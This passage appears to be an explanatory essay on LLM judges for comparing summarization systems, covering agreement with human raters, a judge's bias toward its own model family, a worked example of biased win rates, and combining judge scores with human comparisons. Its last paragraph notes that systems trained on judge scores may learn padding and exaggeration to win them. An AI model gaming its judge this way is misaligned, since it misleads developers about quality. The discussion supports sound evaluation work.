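People get tired, disagree and overlook confidently stated errors, while an LLM judge can check every summary against its source. In 78% of settings in Shaib and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 picked the summarization system that people preferred. Without an LLM judge, developers who want to compare dozens of versions of a program each week would often have only ROUGE or BERTScore.

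Only human comparisons can show how large an automatic judge's bias is, and that bias can change with the systems being compared. A judge may agree with readers when it compares two older models, then favour a new model from its own family. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 and the reward model they trained both had large errors when estimating win rates alone, but combining either one with human choices reduced the error.

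An automatic judge can agree with people often and still favor one system. Suppose systems A and B are equally good, and the judge disagrees with people on 20 of every 100 pairs, wrongly picking A in 15 and B in 5. It agrees with people 80% of the time, which may be as often as they agree with one another, but it picks A in 60% of the comparisons. Using it on 10,000 pairs would make that wrong result look certain. The same judge is useful when its scores are combined with human comparisons. Its choices have a correlation of 0.61 with the human ones, so a combined estimate with 100 human comparisons is about as precise as one from 160 human comparisons alone, and the judge's bias toward A cancels out.

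Replacing human comparisons with an automatic judge is riskier still when developers use the judge's scores to train or select systems. The judges that Xu and colleagues tested often gave texts higher scores when only padding or exaggeration had been added, and a system trained on such scores may learn to produce both. Validating the judge on ordinary outputs from before the training can't detect this, so people need to keep comparing a random sample of the new outputs. The 300 comparisons the city was going to pay for would serve that purpose.
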